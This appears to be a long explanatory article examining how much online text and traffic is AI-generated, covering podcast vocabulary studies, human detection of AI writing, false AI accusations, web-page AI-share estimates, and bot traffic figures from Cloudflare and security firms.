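The claim about LLM-speak is difficult to test on Reddit. If "delve" becomes more common there, people may have picked the word up from ChatGPT, or they may have asked ChatGPT to write or polish their posts. The text looks the same either way. Researchers have avoided this problem by studying unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in generated text.

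In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. They have since enlarged the study to 824,634 episodes from 2017 to April 2026, and they used a classifier to discard episodes that sounded scripted. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mix whose popularity had tracked that of "delve" before November 2022.

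In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The gap was just over 30% in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with imaginary release dates before the real one, so it is unlikely that these words were already becoming more common.

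"Delve" then fell out of fashion. In the last six months of the data, science and technology podcasters used it about 15% less than the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models use it less too. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed popular.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change somebody's vocabulary. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed its choice of words. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the participants' existing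 preferences can't explain the difference. However, the experiment lasted only one session, so it didn't measure whether the effect persisted.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek found a similar effect in a smaller collection in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025). They compared about 11 million words of science and technology podcasts from before 2022, mostly from 2019 to 2021, with another 11 million from 2023 to 2025. Use of 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI rose by a weighted average of roughly 23%, while synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" barely changed as a group. However, six of the 20 words, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common.

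These percentages make the change sound bigger than it is. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 2.9 uses per million words to 4.3. The 20 words together rose from about 214 uses per million to about 223, because the largest percentage increases were in rare words. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear one extra use of these words in about 12 hours of conversation.

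So Altman was right that real people have picked up some LLM-speak, but imitation on this scale would hardly make a forum feel "very fake". The effect could be larger in writing, or in features other than vocabulary, such as sentence structure. Still, a simpler explanation for posts that sound like ChatGPT is that the people who posted them used ChatGPT to write them. Neither podcast study measures how common this is, because both were designed to exclude it.

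Posts can also look machine-made without people imitating chatbots, because language models learned to write from human text, which probably included many forum posts. Someone who has always written in tidy paragraphs, with a cheerful summary at the end, may now sound like a chatbot without ever having used one.

### Can readers tell the difference?

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Altman's situation. It paired real Reddit threads with artificial ones that a language model wrote on the same topics, with the same length and structure. The 203 participants saw the two versions side by side and correctly picked the human one 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right more often when the artificial thread came from OpenAI's GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Meta's Llama 3 70B (56%), which people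 can run on their own computers.

Spotting artificial writing on Reddit is harder than this test in one respect, because the participants knew that exactly one of the two threads was artificial and could compare them. The models were also from 2024, and the researchers gave them only a minimal prompt without personas. A bot operator in late 2026 can use much better models and write more careful instructions.

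Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or jokes in the AI threads. Others mentioned excessive politeness, or commenters who agreed too readily. These are reasonable clues, but people who have just found a tool they like also tend to be positive and to agree with each other, so praise for Codex could seem artificial even if every commenter was human.

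People do no better with more formal writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of six language models, some of them quite small. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants did no better than chance at saying whether a research summary was written by a person, a model, or a person with a model's help. In 32 judgements of summaries that people had written unaided, participants gave the right answer 14 times and suspected some use of AI the other 18.

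Some readers are very good at telling AI writing from human writing, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from language models. Four of the nine did not use language models for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models to write or edit. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones.

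The frequent users knew which words and phrases the models overused, while the novices were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. The novices also expected human writing to be more grammatical than AI writing, when the opposite is true. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles, including some the researchers had paraphrased or disguised. Individuals were less reliable. One caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound human.

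Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and a two-sentence comment has far fewer clues in it than an article does. Their findings about experts may therefore not extend to Altman's judgment of posts, even though he presumably reads a lot of ChatGPT's output. There were also only five experts, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done extremely well.

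Practice helps if readers find out when they are wrong. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one human and one from GPT-4o, and told a randomly chosen group after each pair whether they had answered correctly. The preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), reports that this feedback taught people to tell the texts apart and corrected their false confidence. Reddit and X provide no such feedback, so someone who silently dismisses a post as AI almost never learns who wrote it, and can go on making the same mistake for years while feeling more experienced. In a survey for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), most users of question-and-answer forums were confident they could recognise AI content, but interviewees in the same study often struggled to do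 so.

### When people accuse each other

Readers can mistake a machine for a person, as the debaters on r/changemyview did for four months, or a person for a machine. The first error makes bots seem rarer than they are, and the second makes them seem more common. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, and readers looking for fakes will tend to mistake more people for machines.

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people try to work out whether images and videos are real, became more suspicious of everything over a year without getting better at telling real from AI. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examined 285 posts whose submitters had disclosed the answer. The forum's collective verdict was right 72% of the time. Members wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. Over the year studied,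 the odds that they would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the AI items, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Submitters may well have picked unusually tricky items, and the study didn't cover text, but readers of text could easily become more suspicious in the same way.

Some accusations of AI authorship are certainly false. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that about 4% alleged AI authorship. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer complained in 2024 that most of the book was "AI generated", and another wrote in 2025 that the book read "like copied from ChatGPT". Dibia thinks people now use "AI-generated" to mean generic or badly written. Guides to computer security exams, which are formulaic because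 they follow a published syllabus, attracted several accusations.

Other reviewers had better evidence, such as authors who didn't seem to exist or photographs of the wrong plants in a gardening guide. Finding such evidence doesn't depend on judging the prose, and several readers of the same book sometimes found it independently. Suspicion is therefore useful when it comes with a reason that others can check, but about a fifth of the accusations came with no reason.

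People were using "bot" as an insult well before ChatGPT was released. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) analyzes more than nine million accusations posted on English-language Twitter between 2007 and 2022. Until 2016, users mostly accused accounts that did mechanical things, such as posting "good morning" over and over. From 2017, the words most closely associated with "bot" were "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and most accusations occurred in arguments about subjects such as elections and vaccines. Accounts with more accusers were barely more likely to get a high score from Botometer, the bot-detection program (the correlation was 0.08). That figure isn't conclusive, since Botometer also missed nearly all of the fox8 bots, but it is hard to believe that software ran so many of the accounts accused in political arguments.

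Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say editors' detection software wrongly flagged their work as AI, and on the fear that a false result could ruin someone's reputation or lose them a job before they can disprove it.

General distrust may also harm people whom nobody has accused. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI writing assistant. According to Dibia, trust drops in this way when readers believe they are looking at a mixture of AI and human writing, which is what people now believe about Reddit and X. A fairly small number of bots could therefore make readers doubt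 a much larger number of people.

Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant for volunteers on mental health forums, worried that if members knew such a tool existed, they would begin to doubt whether any given reply came from a person who had read their post and cared about it. Better AI wouldn't solve the problem, because members would doubt even replies that people had written without help. The worry is plausible, especially on a forum where people come for sympathy, but it is only a prediction.

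There is little evidence of actual damage to communities. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* raises the question of whether suspicion undermines forums that depend on shared experience, but doesn't answer it. Dibia found that books accused of AI authorship ranked no lower on Amazon than the others. This is only slightly reassuring, because the sample contained only bestsellers and would have excluded any book that suspicion had kept from becoming one.

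### From a feeling to a number

A rough calculation from Russell and colleagues' results suggests that the novices in their study would suspect about 52% of the posts on a forum written entirely by people and about 57% on one written entirely by language models. The two forums would seem almost equally fake to them, so we could infer almost nothing from their impression about how much AI text a forum contained.

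If the frequent users could judge short posts as well as they judged articles, they would suspect 4% of the posts on the all-human forum and 93% on the all-AI one, so their impressions would be informative. Even they would overestimate the share of AI posts when it is low, for the same reason that an AI detector does.

Altman's comparison with "a year or two ago" may partly reflect a change in readers. Someone who goes from mistaking 30% of human posts for machine-made ones to mistaking 40% will find a forum noticeably faker, even if no bots have joined it. Altman more or less admitted that he had become more suspicious when he said that astroturfing had made him "extra sensitive". Most other people who spend time online have also heard for a few years that bots are everywhere, and the members of r/RealOrAI grew more suspicious in a single year.

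Even a reader who could always tell AI-generated text from human writing could not count LLM-run accounts, because people post AI-generated text and bots repost human jokes. When posts feel fake, that is a good reason to look at how the accounts behave, and it shows that readers have lost some trust in what they are reading. Altman could compare his feeling about r/ClaudeCode with what he knew about the growth of Codex, and he concluded that the trend was real. He offered nothing similar to support his earlier remark about LLM-run accounts on X. The best support for that remark is X's later removal of chatbot accounts, which was unrelated to how the site felt to him.

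## How much of the text on the web is AI-generated?

About 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The estimate covers public pages, in any language, that have at least a short paragraph of text. It is probably the best estimate because it comes from a very large random sample and corrects for AI detectors' mistakes. Estimates from other studies range from 9% to 50%, but most of those studies counted different things.

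### Five million pages

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so researchers who want a random sample usually draw it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008. Its software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot about once a month, and anyone can download it. An average snapshot holds about 2.7 billion page captures.

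Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They considered only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages and authorship isn't a meaningful question for pages like login screens. About 42% of the captures had too little text to be included.

Most web pages belong to obscure sites, so a simple random sample would include few pages from the best-known ones. To get enough of both, the team used a stratified sample. They sorted domains (addresses such as harvard.edu) into six tiers by PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised in the 1990s. A site scores high if many other high-scoring sites link to it. From each snapshot the team aimed to draw 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and then chose pages at random within each domain. This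 over-represents sites with high PageRank, so the team weighted each kind of page by how common it was in the full snapshot. The full sample contained 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains.

The team ran two AI detectors. Open Pangram, from the company Pangram, is a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, and it scored every page. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, relies on AI text tending to be more predictable than human text. It calculates how predictable a text is to one language model and compares that with how predictable a closely related model's guesses are. Binoculars scored only pages with some English, because in tests it detected just 15% of AI texts in other languages.

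### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The correction given earlier for a forum works for web pages too. If a detector with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags a share q of pages, the true share of AI pages, p, is

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-generated pages and 5% of human-written ones (invented values). If it flags 6% of all pages, the true AI share is (6 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 1.2%, and roughly four-fifths of the flagged pages are human-written. If it flags 30%, the true share is about 29%. False alarms can therefore badly distort an estimate for 2022 but make little difference to one for 2026. Missed AI text matters more as AI text becomes common. If the same detector caught only 70% of AI-generated pages, a 30% flag rate would mean a true share of about 38%.

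The two error rates are hard to measure on real web pages. To estimate the false alarm rate, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022, when there was very little AI text on the web, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The mistakes were clustered on the same sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates more than to prose. Assuming a 1% false alarm rate would therefore have led to a large overestimate of the amount of AI text. To check that the old pages were written by humans, the team ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two.

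To measure sensitivity, the team used texts from public test collections that were known to be written by a language model. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in a large English collection but only 36% of those in a multilingual one. The team left out any collection that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including those would have raised Open Pangram's apparent sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from about 73% to 90% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

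The simple formula applies one sensitivity and one specificity to every page, but the team's Bayesian model lets them vary. Specificity can differ by detector, language, text length, type of domain and PageRank tier, and sensitivity can differ by detector and language. Both can also shift once after 2021, because newer language models may be easier or harder to detect. The result is a 95% credible interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in all these rates and has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold.

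Knowing how often a detector errs across five million pages doesn't tell us whether it erred on a particular text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's writer denies using AI.

### About a quarter, with some doubt

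An estimated 22.9% to 24.4% of text on the web was AI-generated in August 2026 (95% credible interval). AI text was rare before 2022. Its share grew by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. The team tried 16 other versions of the model. Fourteen let the detectors' error rates shift once and the amount of AI text change over time, and these gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version that kept the error rates at their pre-2022 values gave 27.7%, but it fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the team let the detectors' specificity change gradually instead of once, and the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

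The pilot exposes a problem that more data from Common Crawl would not solve. If a detector flags more pages each year, either there is more AI text or the detector is mistaking more human text for AI text, and web pages have no labels to show which. More AI text is much more likely. For false alarms to account for most of the rise, people would have had to start writing far more like machines within three or four years, and the change in podcasters' vocabulary was tiny by comparison. Still, the estimate has to assume that this did not happen.

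Binoculars, the second detector, contributed little to the estimate. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, although it had caught 34% to 73% of AI texts in the test collections. In the model, it performed hardly better than chance, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram and the correction of its errors. The figure for 2026 may be slightly too high, because the corrected share for December 2021 was still about 2%, when the true share must have been close to zero.

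For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) didn't rely on an AI detector for some of their evidence. They counted stylistic habits that language models are known for on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they remain uncommon. These counts don't show what share of pages is AI-generated, since people use em dashes too, but a near doubling within three years is hard to explain without a lot of AI text.

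### Small sites, large sites and newspapers

AI text is most common on sites that hardly anybody links to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier and 11.6% in the most central one. The most central tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. The two least central tiers contain 99% of domains, among them a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. These businesses probably have no copywriter, so a free chatbot is an attractive substitute.

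The two lowest tiers account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, largely because they hold about 70% of the pages. AI text also spread faster there, rising by 24 percentage points, compared with 16 in the other four tiers.

The estimates also vary by type of domain. For August 2026, they are 29.5% of pages on .com addresses, 20.4% on .net, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Commercial and government sites differ in other ways, such as how often they publish in English, so the team also adjusted the comparison for language, text length and tier. This reduced the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9, which suggests that most of it is due to the type of site itself.

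AI text appears on 32.8% of pages in English only, 20.2% of pages that combine English with another language, and 17.0% of pages with no English. The last figure is much less certain than the others because only Open Pangram scored those pages, and it misses most AI text in languages other than English. The test collection used to measure how much it misses also contains output from 2023 models. Among the versions of the model that gave an overall share close to 24%, the share for pages with no English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, and the share for English pages was always much higher.

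American newspapers show a similar split between large and small publishers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. An independent test had found that the detector wrongly flags about 0.08% of human texts, so false alarms can't explain much of the AI use it found.

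The share of articles flagged varies widely by newspaper and type of article. At newspapers owned by Advance Publications, the detector flagged 81% of weather reports. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. The contributors whose pieces it flagged included senators and Nobel laureates. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

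In these newspapers, unlike on the wider web, AI-generated text is less common in English than in other languages. The detector flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Russell and colleagues suggest that bilingual local outlets rely more on translation software and other automation. If so, English's higher share on the wider web may depend less on the language than on who is publishing and why.

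### Why the published figures range from 9% to 50%

Two more studies are widely quoted. Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, examined new articles in Common Crawl for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used pages from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, and treated the date the archive first saved each page as its publication date.

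| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
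| Graphite | New English articles, if mostly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in American newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% |

The most important difference is between new pages and all pages. Suppose a website has 1,000 pages, all written by people, and adds 100 a year, half of them written by AI. After one year, AI will have written 50 of 1,100 pages, or 4.5%. After five years, it will have written 250 of 1,500, or about 17%. A researcher who counts only new pages will report 50% every year. Both ways of counting are correct, but describing that 50% as "half the internet" in a headline mistakes new pages for all pages.

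The two Pew figures come from the same snapshot and differ partly for this reason. They also differ because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods. Dated pages are probably mostly news stories and blog posts, which people are more likely to generate with AI than a page listing opening hours. The 35% figure therefore covers only recent pages with dates and may not apply to recent pages in general.

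Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, a year earlier and with a different archive. They also used Pangram, but tested it on only 20 human and 20 AI texts of each length, which is too few to establish a low error rate. A better reason to trust it is that it found practically no AI text on pages archived just before ChatGPT's release. Their method may underestimate the share for new pages, because the Internet Archive sometimes first saves a page years after its publication, and those older pages would count as new.

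In October 2025, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It relied on a single detector, Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI and missed 0.6% of AI articles. Correcting for these error rates lowers a measured share of 50% to 48%, so the errors alone could have created a narrow lead. The 2026 study that replaced it averaged three detectors, each with a false-alarm rate below 2%. It found an AI share of 49.6% at the start of 2025, 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in early 2026.

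That is a tie, which journalists can describe in different ways. The news site Axios covered the 2025 study under the headline *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) and the new one under *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026).

The 10% in the Pew study is harder to reconcile with the 24% in Visokay and colleagues' work. Both teams sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, included old pages, and used Open Pangram. The gap is even wider for English pages alone, at 10% against about 33%. Pew kept short pages, which seldom contain AI text, and fed the detector each page's whole text, including menus and other clutter. It also made no correction for AI text that the detector missed. According to Visokay and colleagues, the detector would have flagged between 13% and 19% of their English captures if they had also kept short pages and used the whole text.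 Pew's 10% is below that range, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range "brackets" it.

Some of the gap is therefore still unexplained, though it may come from the two teams' different cut-offs for flagging text as AI-generated. The teams agree on the ranking of domains, which is more trustworthy than the percentage for any one of them. In early 2026, Pew found AI text on around 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

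Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all use detectors from Pangram. The company gave two of the teams free or subsidised access, and some of its staff co-wrote the newspaper study. There is no sign that it influenced the findings, but a shared flaw in its detectors would affect most of this research. Graphite's study is somewhat reassuring, because detectors from two other companies, GPTZero and Copyleaks, showed a similar trend. GPTZero also agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 newspaper articles.

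### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has barely changed since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has been rising faster than ever over the same period. Part of the difference is again that one measures new pages and the other includes old ones. On the imaginary website, the AI share of new pages stays at 50% while the AI share of all pages keeps rising.

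This can't be the whole explanation, because the imaginary website's AI share grows more slowly each year. It rises by 4.5 points in the first year, 3.8 in the second and 3.2 in the third, since each batch of new pages joins a larger total. Something else must have changed for growth to speed up.

One likely cause is that the two studies looked at different kinds of pages. Graphite counted only English articles and lists that had a publication date and code identifying them as articles. Many of these come from companies that publish to appear in search results, which gave them a reason to try ChatGPT immediately. Graphite suspects they stopped expanding its use when they found that AI articles did poorly in search. The Common Crawl sample also contains shop pages, product descriptions and hairdressers' websites, whose owners may have taken up AI later. Pages that combine English with another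 language fit this explanation well, since their AI share grew by only 2.7 points a year until January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year after that.

Revised pages are another possible cause. If a roofing contractor asks ChatGPT to improve a page from 2015, the Common Crawl estimate counts that page as AI-generated instead of human-written, but it never counts as a new article. The number of new pages may also have increased, because AI makes them cheap to produce. Graphite reports only shares, which would stay at 50% if AI and human articles both doubled.

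The definitions also differ. Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote most of it, whereas Visokay and colleagues include pages that AI only edited, so an increase in light editing would raise their figure but not Graphite's. This difference probably explains little, at least for articles, because Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's sample.

The acceleration may also be partly an error, because it depends on the assumption that the detector's false-alarm rate shifted only once. In the pilot that dropped this assumption, the rise at the end became a decline. Pew's uncorrected figures also accelerate, from 3.8% of .com pages in early 2024 to 5.5% a year later and 9.4% a year after that, but they come from the same detector. The stylistic evidence is mixed. Em dashes became 78% more common between early 2025 and early 2026, while words such as "delve" and "tapestry" rose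 only about 5% as a group. Neither trend is conclusive, because AI companies keep changing how their models write. On balance, some acceleration seems likely, though its exact rate is less certain than the continued spread of AI text.

### What a count of web pages leaves out

Common Crawl's software can't log in, open an app or enter a site that blocks it, so most large social media platforms are missing from the sample, even when their posts are publicly visible. The 24% figure doesn't cover the accounts on X that Altman was describing, and the share there could be lower or much higher.

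Short texts are missing too, because a single comment, review or post would rarely reach 500 characters. Where many comments appear together on one page, the detector scores them as one document, so a page with 50 human comments and 50 bot comments gets a single result. Images, audio and video don't count.

The estimate also includes text that a person wrote and a language model revised. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts in one collection that people and models had written together. The study has no separate figure for pages written entirely by AI, and other research is too inconsistent for a good estimate. Mixed articles made up more than 40% of those flagged in American newspapers but were rare in Graphite's sample.

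The dead internet theory is about machines replacing people, which not all AI-generated text does. A restaurant owner who asks ChatGPT to describe the menu is still a real person running a real business, while a network of invented experts who recommend the same supplement has no real experts behind it. The 24% includes both kinds of text, so it is best to treat that figure as an upper limit on the share of pages in the sample that have no human author.

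Finally, the estimate measures prevalence and not exposure, since every page counts equally, however many people read it.

### The forecast of 99%

Timothy Shoup's forecast that AI might make 99% or more of online content by 2030 at the latest was only one possible scenario, though it sounds absurd next to these numbers. It appeared in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, in *What If 99% of the Metaverse Is Made by AI?* (Hvitved, 2022). Sofie Hvitved, Shoup's colleague, wrote in the same article that forecasting a particular percentage "would be a futile exercise", a caveat that people who quote the 99% usually leave out.

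The earliest date in the forecast, 2025, has passed, and the current shares, a quarter of pages and half of new articles, are far below 99%. If the share of pages with AI text kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would be a little under 60% at the end of 2030. That would be an enormous change, but still far short of the forecast. Growth could speed up again, but to reach 99%, the web would have to go from about one page with AI text for every three without, as in August 2026, to 99 for every one.

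The imaginary website shows why 99% is so difficult to reach. As long as people write half of the new pages, the AI share of all pages can approach 50% but never pass it. To reach 99%, AI would have to write nearly all new pages, and either there would have to be enough of them to make everything people had already written a tiny share of the total, or old pages would have to be deleted or rewritten en masse. Machines could produce that many pages cheaply, so it isn't impossible, but Common Crawl would have to save them and somebody would have to pay to keep them online.

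These studies can't completely refute Shoup's forecast because it was about all content, including the posts, images and videos that they don't measure. For longer text on the open web, however, the forecast would come true by 2030 only if the current trend changed sharply.

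## Do bots make up most web traffic?

Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 but only 35.5% of web requests of all kinds between July and September, on sites that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites. Mixing up the two measures gives the impression that bots suddenly overtook humans in 2026. Neither measure has much to do with who writes the posts and articles that people read.

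### What counts as a request

When you open a news article, your browser first requests an HTML file, which contains the page's text and layout. It then sends a separate request for each photograph, font and script the page needs, often dozens in all. A crawler that collects only text can stop after the HTML file. Suppose a person opens 10 pages with 50 extra files each, and a crawler fetches 20 pages without any extra files. The crawler has made two-thirds of the 30 page requests but less than 4% of all 530 requests.

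Cloudflare (2025) looked at "verified" bots, whose operators it can confirm, and attributed 40% of their traffic to search engine crawlers, 20% to AI crawlers and 13% to tools that help sites rank higher in search results. Other bots copy prices from shops or try stolen passwords on login pages. Traffic totals count bots that post spam comments together with bots that only read pages.

Failed requests also count as bot traffic. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's public data, 37% of crawler requests between July and September 2026 got the kind of error code servers send when they refuse a request or can't find the page, up from 14% a year earlier. If a refused crawler tries again, the extra request raises the bot share.

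### Did bots overtake people in June 2026?

In September 2025, Cloudflare attributed nearly a third of internet traffic to bots, a figure that Gizmodo connected with Altman's posts about fake accounts. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on X that bots had overtaken people online "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had expected this to happen in 2027 and said the growth of AI agents had brought it forward. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) put the bot share at 57.5%. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) noted that it had been only 30% nine months earlier.

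The 30% figure covers requests of every kind, while the 57.5% figure covers only requests for HTML pages. According to the *Glossary* for Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics site, Radar now shows HTML requests by default because they are closer to "traditional web traffic". In December 2025, Cloudflare still described Radar's figures as covering all types of content. On 20 May 2026, two weeks before Prince's post, Cloudflare (2026) announced the option to filter the bot chart by content type.

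The change looks much smaller when figures for the same type of request are compared. TechnologyChecker puts the bot share of all requests at 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of about five points. For page requests, PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that humans made an average of 43.5% in 2025, which leaves about 56.5% for bots, one point below the figure Prince announced.

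Bots had already made most page requests a year before Prince said they had overtaken people. According to Cloudflare, bots other than Googlebot and AI crawlers led humans by as much as 25 percentage points in the first few days of June 2025. The two groups' shares can't total more than 100%, so at the peak of that lead humans made at most 37.5% of requests and bots of all kinds made at least 62.5%, a larger share than bots had when Prince made his statement. The human share had recovered to 47% by 2 December 2025 and then fell again.

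In June 2026, bots made about 35% of all requests but 57.5% of page requests. These figures are consistent if people send about two and a half times as many requests as bots do for each page they open, which is plausible because browsers also load images and scripts.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of choosing the page figure to promote Cloudflare's plans to charge AI companies for crawling. The post is right that his claim about the internet's history was false, but counting page requests is reasonable, since a single visit can also request 50 icons. Lowyat.NET's *Cloudflare CEO* reports that Prince admitted the date of the crossover was unclear because the data was "a bit messy". He was probably mistaken about the cause. In the third quarter of 2026, bots that fetch pages in response to a user's question made only 3.7%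 of the AI crawler requests in Cloudflare's data, against 48% for bots that collect training data. Agents that don't identify themselves could raise the 3.7% figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Bots' share of web traffic can rise without people leaving the web. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Someone who used to open three pages to find an answer and now asks an agent has replaced three human requests with perhaps 20 bot requests. Human traffic has grown too. Cloudflare's index of internet traffic, which excludes bots, rose by 19% during 2025, though some of that growth may have come from agents that Cloudflare mistook for people.

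### What the security companies count

Imperva, a security company, estimated that bots made up 52% of web traffic in 2016 and 49.6% in 2023. Its owner, Thales, has since reported 51% for 2024 and 53% for 2025, according to *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says* (Williams, 2026). Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) covers bot activity in 2025, though the 53% is often given as a figure for 2026. If the methods stayed roughly the same, the bot share rose by one percentage point in nine years, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

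Thales and its competitors measure traffic to the sites they protect. This sample is biased because companies with a bot problem are more likely to pay for protection. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) acknowledges that its data doesn't represent the whole internet. Cloudflare's network is broader, but it covers only Cloudflare's customers.

| Source | What it covers | Period | Bot share |
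|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Traffic to sites it protects | 2016 | 52% |
| Imperva | Traffic to sites it protects | 2023 | 49.6% |
| Thales | Traffic to sites it protects | 2025 | 53% |
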